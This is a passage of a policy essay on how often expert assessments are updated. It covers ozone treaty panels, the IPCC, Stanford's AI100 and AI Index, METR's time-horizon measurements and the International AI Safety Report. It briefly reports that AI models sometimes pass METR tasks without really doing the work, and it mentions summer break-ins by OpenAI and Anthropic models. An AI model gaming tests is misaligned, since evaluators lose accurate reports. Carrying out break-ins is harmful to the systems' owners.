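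Faster screening and extraction would not have solved all of Cochrane's problems. About 40% of the missing Covid-19 trials came out while a finished version was waiting for publication, and software does not replace a lost grant or make it clear to readers that a team has stopped updating its review. But a review that takes days to redo might not need to be living at all. A health ministry could have it rerun shortly before a decision, with people checking the result, instead of paying a team to watch the literature for years. The ministry would still need to watch for new studies that required a fresh decision, but an automated search could do much of that work.

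Cochrane is now running its own test of AI tools. It received 48 proposals and shortlisted two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five in reserve, according to Cochrane Caribbean's *Cochrane Launches Pioneering Study to Assess AI Tools in Evidence Synthesis*. Researchers will compare the tools with the usual pairs of human reviewers in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. Cochrane expected the results in the latter part of 2026. The study's protocol, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, uses a design from drug trials that lets the researchers add or drop tools during the study, to avoid testing software that has already been replaced.

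## Standing panels on ozone and climate

Many Covid-19 living reviews stopped when the grant ended or the authors went back to their ordinary jobs. A standing expert panel should last longer, because governments set it up to keep reporting. The usual models for new panels, including the UN's scientific panel on AI, are the ozone panels and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The ozone panels advise the member governments of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They report every year, and their advice has led to binding limits within about two years. The IPCC's main reports have come out up to eight years apart.

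### Who sits on the ozone panels

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the member governments, called the parties, to assess their controls at least every four years from 1990, and expert panels have a year to report. The parties approved the first panels in 1989. There are now three, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*. One covers the atmosphere, another covers the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), studies which substitutes for the controlled chemicals work and what they cost.

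*Decision XXIV/8* of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol sets the rules for the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. The panel should have 18 to 22 members, about half from developing countries, who serve renewable terms of up to four years. Governments nominate members, but members take no instructions from governments or employers. A party's current representatives cannot join. Members disclose their jobs, shares and patents every year, and anyone who keeps an interest secret for commercial reasons must stay out of discussions of related topics. The panel works by consensus, notes minority views and does not recommend policy.

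TEAP has five committees of about 20 people each, covering foams, fire suppression, the pesticide methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration and air conditioning. Members are volunteers, and many work in the industries concerned. TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) lists 21 members and includes a disclaimer on behalf of "the companies and organizations that employ them".

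TEAP times its reports to the parties' meetings. It usually finishes a progress report in May or June, just before the parties' working group meets, and the parties make decisions late in the year. In May 2026 TEAP published its progress report and an estimate of how much money developing countries would need to comply in 2027–2029. It added a supplement to the estimate in September, and in November the parties agreed on $695 million. The progress report also evaluated a method Canada had submitted for destroying unwanted chemicals with superheated steam, and the parties approved it at the November meeting. By comparison, OTA's reports often came too late for the committee session they were meant for.

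The full assessments come out every four years. For the 2026 edition of the scientific one, the authors held their last meeting on 20–24 July, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). (NOAA is the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.)

### From a finding to a binding limit

Changes to a treaty usually bind only the governments that ratify them, which can take years. Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol avoids this for chemicals already listed by letting the parties "adjust" the limits and dates on the basis of the panels' assessments. A change must be proposed at least six months before the meeting. The parties try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The decision binds every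 party and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies governments, under a clause given in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

One early adjustment concerned HCFCs, which manufacturers adopted as temporary replacements for the more destructive CFCs. The treaty capped each developed country's yearly use of HCFCs at its 1989 level plus 3.1% of its 1989 use of CFCs. The panels completed a round of assessments in 1994. On 7 December 1995, the parties cut the 3.1% to 2.8% "on the basis of the assessments", according to the Parties to the Montreal Protocol's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The cut took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), eight months after the decision and about two years after the assessments.

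This change cut the allowance by only about a tenth, but the parties have used the same procedure for much larger changes. In September 2007 they brought forward the end of HCFC production and use by ten years, and that adjustment also took effect eight months later, in May 2008.

The parties cannot use their quick procedure to add a chemical to the lists. That requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. HFCs, which replaced CFCs and HCFCs in many refrigerators, do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties added them in October 2016 through the Kigali Amendment, which came into force in January 2019. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The European Commission's power over the AI Act's high-risk list has a similar limit, but the ozone parties have used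 their quick procedure repeatedly.

### Emissions that nobody reported

The parties had banned almost all production of CFC-11, once a common ingredient of insulating foam, from 2010. In May 2018 Montzka, Dutton and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that emissions were rising again. The increase had begun around 2012 and amounted to about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. The industry association EFCTC pointed out that this added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere, which contains the ozone layer, but somebody was apparently making the banned chemical on a large scale.

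NOAA scientists found the increase in their long-running measurements of the air. The panels had no comparable way to detect it, because their production figures come largely from governments and companies, and illegal producers do not report. Detection took more than five years, longer than the interval between full assessments.

The response was much faster. In November 2018, six months after the paper, the parties agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions", according to IISD, a policy institute that follows environmental negotiations. They asked the scientific panel to examine the measurements and TEAP to identify possible sources. Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, exposed illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers in China. Emissions were already falling by the time Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues published *Report on the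 Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (2021) for the scientific panel. According to EIA (2021), nobody yet knew the exact scale of the emissions, or how much CFC-11 remained in old products and could leak out.

The same problem remains for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making HCFC-22. According to EFCTC (2025), emissions estimated from air measurements exceeded reported emissions by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes in 2023. The gap was about the same the year before. In November 2026 the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that lack them, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

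One of the treaty's assumptions is also out of date. The parties do not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects losses of 3.6% if nothing changes. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so removing it would probably take an amendment.

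### Why the ozone panels kept pace

Supporters usually credit the narrowness of the problem. TEAP's committees work from a list of chemicals and a list of uses, and ask whether each use has an alternative that works at an acceptable cost. The answer changes when a manufacturer brings out a new refrigerant or propellant, which takes years of testing, so an annual report is frequent enough. In November 2026 the parties reduced routine reporting by the foam and methyl bromide committees, where change has slowed, to once every two years.

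Industry engineers also shortened the wait for evidence, because an engineer testing a substitute knows how it performs long before anyone publishes a paper about it. Stefan Reimann, who led the 2026 study, credits the treaty's success to science, politics and industry having "worked closely together", according to *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026).

The arrangement is risky because the engineers work for companies that sell both the chemicals and the substitutes. Disclosure rules reduce the risk, as does competition among companies that sell substitutes. Large CFC producers also expected to profit from the replacements, which gave them a reason to say that replacements would work. Companies have much less reason to look for leaks in their own factories. The ozone panels seem to have been most current on substitutes, where industry's knowledge and interests both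 helped, and slowest on emissions, where independent air measurements revealed problems that did not appear in the official figures.

A third explanation, which I think matters at least as much, is that the treaty lets the parties act on the advice quickly. The same experts would have had less effect if every new date had needed ratification.

### The IPCC's long cycle

The IPCC works in cycles of five to seven years. In each cycle it publishes volumes on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on cutting emissions, followed by a synthesis. Hundreds of volunteer scientists assess published research and answer comments on successive drafts. For the physical science volume of the sixth assessment, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 comments.

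Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, continuing until nobody objects. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates accept the chapters without negotiating them line by line.

The physical science volume covered papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021, and the IPCC published it 190 days later, on 9 August. The approval session, from 26 July to 6 August, took up only 12 of those days.

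The update interval matters far more. The previous physical science volume had come out in September 2013, and the next is unlikely before spring 2028. If it appears in May 2028, the interval will be 81 months, and the average age of the evidence over that period will be

$$6.2 + \frac{81}{2} \approx 47 \text{ months}$$

That is nearly four years, and abolishing line-by-line approval would shorten it by less than two weeks. Readers in December 2026 are relying on a cut-off almost six years old.

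Some findings were out of date by the day of publication. The volume estimated that people could emit another 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world had used about an eighth of that budget by the time the volume came out. The volume on cutting emissions, published in April 2022, reported that the unit cost of solar energy had fallen by 85% between 2010 and 2019, so the comparison ended more than two years before publication. In 2023 the price of solar panels fell by roughly half.

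### A yearly update of the main numbers

Since 2023 a group led by Piers Forster, a climate scientist at the University of Leeds, has filled part of the gap by recalculating the main indicators from the physical science volume each June. These include emissions, greenhouse gas concentrations, temperatures and how fast the Earth is accumulating heat. The group follows the IPCC's methods as closely as possible, according to the Science Media Centre's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 25*, so readers can compare its numbers with the IPCC's.

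The first edition halved the estimate of the remaining carbon budget to 250 billion tonnes from the start of 2023. Emissions since 2020 accounted for a little less than half of the drop, and the rest came mostly from revised estimates. In the fourth edition, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) put human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and expected it to pass 1.5°C in about four years. The IPCC's headline figure in 2021 was 1.07°C, an average for 2010–2019.

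The fourth edition came out on 11 June 2026, 162 days after the end of the year it covers. With a new edition every 12 months, its evidence is on average about 11 months old, a quarter of the average age for the IPCC volume. According to EU Reporter (2026), more than 70 scientists contributed, and the EU's Copernicus climate service began contracting for the work this year. That gives the series steadier support than most living reviews had. But Forster's group depends on satellites and ocean instruments that others pay for, and it warns in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that public funding decisions threaten some of the measurements.

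The series has a narrow scope and does not assess the harm from warming, how well people are adapting, or which ways of cutting emissions have become cheaper. It also keeps the sixth assessment's framework, so it updates the numbers without reviewing whether the questions should change.

### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, and governments agreed six months later to publish its synthesis in 2029. They have not agreed on dates for the three volumes that come first. The October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on them, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

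The dispute is about the second global stocktake, a review under the Paris Agreement of the world's progress on climate change, which ends at the COP33 summit in late 2028. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes out in time. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. They argue that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of reviewing drafts and let more countries take part, according to Basu, in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026). Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four timetables left on the table:

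| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science volume would come out at almost the same time under all four timetables. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest timetables the other two volumes would come out too late for it, though in time for the political negotiations at the summit. Those who want a slower timetable also have a fair point about workload, since the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025. But a stocktake without a current assessment of how to cut emissions would suit governments that would rather not cut them, and a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

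Governments also failed in October to agree on a budget, and the IPCC risked having no money for its work in 2027. They approved one early on 4 December after a three-day online meeting, but put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). IPCC chair Jim Skea had said in April that finishing all three volumes by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

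### Does slowness give the IPCC its authority?

Defenders of the IPCC's procedure argue that a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it in the next negotiation. Keating notes in *Q&A* (2026) that climate analysts credit the fifth assessment with informing the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. This gives the argument some support, but it is hard to say how much the approval contributed, because the 2015 talks cannot be rerun with a faster, less official report.

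The ozone panels show that governments will act on expert reports they have not approved line by line. The parties negotiate over what to do and leave the text to the experts. They may have found this easier because substitutes for CFCs were available and fairly cheap, so few governments had much reason to attack the evidence. Cutting fossil fuel use affects far more of the economy, so a climate report without government approval would probably face more challenges.

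Approval takes the IPCC little time; the 2021 session lasted 12 days. More time is lost to the need for consensus on everything else, including the schedule, because a few governments can hold up a report without disputing its contents. This is harder under the Montreal Protocol, where adjustments can pass by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Forster's yearly papers avoid these delays because they can be published without governments' agreement. But governments haven't approved the papers' figures, so a negotiator who accepted 1.07°C in 2021 can question 1.37°C today.

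## Stanford's five-yearly AI study, the annual AI Index and continuous measurement

Climate scientists publish a full assessment every several years and a short update every June. AI assessments come out at a wider range of intervals. Stanford University publishes a broad study every five years and a statistical index every year, while two research groups, METR and Epoch AI, add measurements as companies release new models. These are all rolling assessments, but none has the official standing of the IPCC or the International AI Safety Report.

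### A new panel every five years

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, grew out of a panel that the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, held in 2008–09. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz thought the panel's questions were too large for a single study and proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014. The standing committee that runs it recruits a new panel every five years to write a report, so nobody revises the text between editions.

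The first panel reported in September 2016 and described what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030. It saw no imminent threat to humanity and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. The committee then drew up 12 standing questions for later panels, such as what the most important advances have been and which dangers are most pressing.

Questions this broad don't go out of date easily, and a panel in 2031 will be able to answer them whatever AI looks like by then. By contrast, the 2021 AI Act proposal centred on the question of what a system is for, which stopped working within two years. But the panels answer in essays, so a reader can only compare editions loosely. A panel can write that AI has advanced faster than earlier panels expected, but not how much faster.

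The second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, came out on 16 September 2021, 14 months before ChatGPT. It discussed OpenAI's GPT-3, then a year old, and reported that such models could write news stories, poems and computer code that readers often could not tell from human work. Its panel also thought the models did not deeply understand the text they processed, and that this limited their use in sensitive work. The report listed chatbots among their applications, along with translation and writing aids.

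The 2021 panel described the technology fairly well but missed how many people would soon use it. Iyad Rahwan of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, who sat on the 2026 panel, makes this criticism in a German-language interview with hpd, *KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden*. He thinks experts underestimated the pace partly because making models and datasets larger worked so well, without the conceptual breakthroughs researchers are used to waiting for.

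The panel could hardly have predicted OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free on the web. An annual report would have missed it too, but would have covered it within a year. AI100's readers had to wait 47 months after the release for an edition that took account of it.

### The 2026 report on the day it came out

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026, almost 62 months after the second. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel. The last of the report's 12 takeaways comes with a warning, quoted in Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026): "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

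Rahwan said the panel made most of its progress at a writing workshop in Oxford early in the year, followed by many rounds of comments from colleagues and the standing committee. If most of the evidence dates from around March, the publication lag was about eight months. The next edition is due in five years, so the evidence will be 8 + 60/2 = 38 months old on average until then. That is less than the IPCC's 47 months, but AI changes much faster than the climate.

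The panel's first takeaway is that scaling, the practice of training AI with ever more computing power and data, is running into limits on both, and that this is "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute" (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Inference-time compute is the computing a model uses while it works on an answer. The headline on Constantin's article was that scaling "is running out of road".

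Five days earlier METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had published an estimate that points the other way, at least on the pace of progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

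Readers who took the panel's takeaway, or the headline, as a forecast of slower progress were therefore misled on the day of publication. The panel's wording holds up better, because one route to better models can have limits while another brings faster progress. The panel also called the pace of the previous five years unprecedented and expected more surprises if that pace continued.

The takeaway on cybersecurity was more clearly out of date. The panel called cybersecurity a major area for the abuse of AI and a "possible area" where powerful systems "might cause real-world harms". But the break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models had already happened that summer, probably after the panel had drafted most of its text. Another takeaway, that risks once seen as science fiction are now emerging, fits those incidents well and reverses the first panel's view of ten years earlier.

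Other takeaways were still sound in November. The panel wrote that AI was transforming mathematics and software development, where progress has been fastest because software can check the answers automatically. It also wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way", since the gains do not show up in economic statistics or company returns. Anthropic's successful flotation that autumn does not contradict this, because a share price reflects what investors expect to earn later. The panel's complaint that the public has had little say in how companies build and deploy AI also stands. American voters had rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures a week earlier, but those votes were about the buildings rather than the models.

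The panel's warning is honest but doesn't help readers much, because it applies equally to every sentence. The takeaway that people can no longer assume photographs and recordings are genuine will probably hold for decades, but the panel should have put a date on the one about scaling.

### A yearly index, and tests that run out

The AI Index began as an idea within AI100 and is now an independent project at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Its nine chapters cover research, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. The Index's staff mostly collect other people's figures, such as test scores, paper counts, investment totals and opinion polls, and plot them year by year. If an edition appears in mid-April with data to the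 end of December, its latest data will be 9.5 months old on average over the year until the next edition.

Stanford HAI (2026) concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure and manage them. Tests that their designers expected to challenge models for years are now saturated within months, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the results to tell them apart.

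SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, is a good example. It gives a model 500 real faults from open-source programs, and automatic tests check each repair. In one year the top score went from 60% to nearly 100%, according to The Decoder. To see why this ends the test's usefulness, suppose that every task is equally difficult, with difficulty $b$, and that a model has ability $\theta$. A standard formula from educational testing gives the chance of solving a task:

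$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model that scores 60% has an ability about 0.4 units above the difficulty of the tasks. If its ability rises by 3 units, its score rises by 37 points to 97%. Another 3 units add only about three points, bringing the score to 99.8%. A third equal gain would add less than one solved task in 500, a difference that could easily be put down to chance.

Real tests mix easy and difficult tasks, so scores take longer to level off. Faulty tasks make them level off sooner by holding the maximum below 100%. Models may also have seen the problems or their solutions during training, since the programs are public. Once scores were near the top of the scale, a reader of the AI Index could not tell from SWE-bench Verified whether software agents had stopped improving or become far better. An editor can replace a saturated test with a harder one, but this restarts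 the yearly series, which is the main reason for repeating the exercise.

The index also contains statements that go out of date between editions. According to Stanford HAI, the technical chapter reports that AI agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts", a figure that describes the agents and tests of a particular few months.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main series, the time horizon, has no built-in maximum because it is measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced it in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

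METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the staff estimate it. They first pay experienced professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times, so that if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can mark them. Then the model attempts every task six times. Staff look for runs in which it got a pass mark without really doing the work, and rescore them. Finally, they fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length $t$ of the task. It can be written as

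$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is one half. With $\beta = 1$, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The curve also gives a rough idea of how fast the AI Index's "one in three" goes out of date. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in the most recent years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that pace, the horizon would have quadrupled in the eight months after the index came out. An agent that failed a third of its tasks in April would fail a ninth of them in December, assuming that $\beta = 1$ and that METR's trend held for those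 tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model can work alone. Models usually finish faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon can also have very different odds of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its human testers knew little about each project beforehand, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by an established employee.

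### Past the end of the ruler

METR added new models to its page on 15 dates between 6 March 2025 and 8 May 2026, or about once a month. Each evaluation takes at least one or two weeks. That is fast enough for this field, but METR ran out of tasks at the upper end of the scale.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whose upper bound fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times (METR, 2026). But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

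Three weeks later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a range of 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its figures. On 8 May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, because the curve needs tasks that a model often fails and METR no longer had enough of them. In August its page still had no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. Timothy B. Lee had warned in April on his site, Understanding AI, that the chart might soon be obsolete (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

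Extending the scale is expensive. If METR paid three people to try each of 30 tasks that take a working month of 160 hours, it would pay for 14,400 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. If horizons double every four months, the human time needed for each new set of tasks grows eightfold in a year. At that rate, raising the maximum from 16 hours to 64 would cover only two doublings, or eight months.

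METR published its replacement on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks estimated to take people much longer, and others with no clear right answer. Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks that software can mark was still exponential. The models did worse on work that needs judgement than on coding. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

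These additions matter more than extending the range of the existing measure would. METR's original tasks suited the way developers train models, since both depend on answers that software can check. An assessment that used only those tasks would become more precise, but only about one kind of work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of such charts, welcomed the change but thought a fuller picture would take much more work.

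### How far to trust the number

The best outside checks suggest that METR's growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the series to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

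If METR has overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time is unaffected. An error that grew with the length of the task would affect it, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found a different problem. Between two and 30 minutes, the length of a task hardly affects how difficult it is for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. So part of the early growth on METR's chart came easily, and a straight line on it doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do has risen steadily.

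Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human testers were few and unrepresentative. METR accepts much of this. METR (2026) cautions against reading too much into time horizons of months or years, because people mostly do projects of that length in teams, while its tasks are designed for one worker.

A government may also care more about what a system does nearly always than what it does half the time. METR calculates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If faulty tasks capped the score at 98%, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

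### Epoch AI's combined scale

The research group Epoch AI handles saturation differently, by combining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI explains that this lets comparisons between models outlast any single test. The index can compare an old model and a new one that were never run on the same test, as long as a third model shares a test with each. When a test saturates, harder ones measure the strongest models, and the old comparisons remain usable. According to Epoch AI, the index drew on nearly 40 tests at launch but covered small models less thoroughly.

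A point on this scale means nothing by itself, so Epoch AI publishes a curve for each test showing the score to expect at each level of the index. A steep curve means the test will saturate quickly. Epoch also translates points into time, and reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This usefully qualifies AI100's worry about who will have access to leading models, and a legislator can check the figure again in six months.

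New tests keep appearing. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, introduced one that uses a complicated board game to test whether models learn from experience, and reported that they struggle to. The same issue noted that GPT-4 holds the record for the longest time at the top of the index. Such a record is weak evidence about abilities that few tests cover, because a combined scale has the same gaps as the tests that go into it.

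### What speed costs

| Series | Time between updates | What it covers | Average age of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | Five years | Technology, economy, science, war, public opinion and law, in essays | About 38 months |
| AI Index | One year | Nine subjects, in statistics | About 9.5 months |
| METR's time horizon | About a month, until May 2026 | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks | Under a month, for models it has measured |

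The last column is estimated as $L + T/2$, using the publication lags assumed above and, for METR, one or two weeks of testing. The estimates improve greatly down the table, but the range of subjects shrinks. A minister can learn nothing from METR's chart about deepfakes, water supplies or the concentration of the industry, all of which AI100 discusses.

The faster series also get less review before publication. AI100's panel spent months answering comments. METR's staff check each other's work for a week or two and then publish, so some mistakes reach the public, as the one in March did. METR does release its analysis code and results, which lets outsiders redo the calculations, but it keeps many of its tasks private, probably to stop models from training on them. Outsiders therefore can't judge the tasks as easily as the arithmetic. Review after publication suits a fast field if people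 volunteer to do it and readers notice the corrections.

How soon a measurement appears depends mostly on the company whose model is being measured. METR published its figure for OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025, the day the model came out, because OpenAI had let it test the model beforehand. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and METR published its figure for that model 77 days later. METR does not promise to cover every release, so the top model on its chart may not be the most capable one available.

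Access also comes with conditions. For its November study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR saw non-public internal evidence, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, and it warned that much of the removed material could be read in more than one way. Outsiders can recalculate a time horizon from METR's public data, but not its estimate that progress has doubled in speed.

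## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

METR and Epoch AI can publish within days partly because no government has to approve their work. Governments have also asked for their own AI assessments. The International AI Safety Report has come out in two full editions since January 2025, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a standing panel of scientists to report on AI every year. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel.

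### How the Safety Report is made

In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), drew on 96 experts. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and a separate group, mostly academics, wrote the text. The second edition involved more than 100 experts. The UK government commissioned the work, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

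The International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. It describes what the technology can do, what risks it poses and how people can reduce them, but does not recommend policies. Specialists comment on early drafts of each part. The advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and campaign groups then comment on the whole draft. The company reviewers have included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

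The governments' nominees give only technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. The IPCC's summaries, by contrast, need the approval of every government delegation. Not requiring approval removes a source of delay, but a government that dislikes a finding can say that it never agreed to it.

Much of the evidence on the newest models comes from the companies that make them. This evidence is available early, but the companies have an interest in what it shows. The International AI Safety Report therefore puts an asterisk in its reference lists beside anything that an AI company published, and beside preprints with at least half their authors at such companies.

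### The January 2025 edition

The writing period for the first edition ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. o3 beat many human experts on some tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including an abstract reasoning test that many researchers, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach.

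Reopening the chapters would have meant another round of review, so Bengio put a two-page note at the front. In it he gives the date writing ended, adds o3 to a chart of test scores and tells readers to bear in mind that AI has gained abilities since the authors assessed the risks. He also mentions R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as a sign that this kind of reasoning was getting cheaper. Footnotes beside several findings, including those on current capabilities and the pace of progress, refer readers to the note.

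The edition appeared on 29 January 2025, 55 days after the cut-off. OpenAI released a smaller version of o3 on 31 January and, on 2 February, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The main text described letting models compute for longer as a new approach that might speed up progress. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, were calling models that do this "background infrastructure" that millions of people used every day.

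Other findings went out of date more slowly. The first edition reported that one company had raised its assessment of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". By that summer Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra safeguards, because they could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The passages on scams and fake intimate images are still broadly right, as is the forecast that progress might be "anything from slow to extremely rapid", which covered almost every possible outcome.

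Bengio's note is an unusually good example of telling readers how current an assessment is, but it could only report what OpenAI had announced. He wrote that the results mattered for cyberattacks, biological risk and loss of control, and that nobody yet had evidence of the model's effects outside tests.

### Two Key Updates

On 15 October 2025 the team published the first of its Key Updates, which are shorter reports on selected subjects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could take months or sometimes weeks. The article that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published with it, and the update itself, recorded these changes:

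| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | In the first Key Update or the article |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from over 100 subjects) | About 5% | About 25% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | About 10% | About 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | About 75% | 85% |
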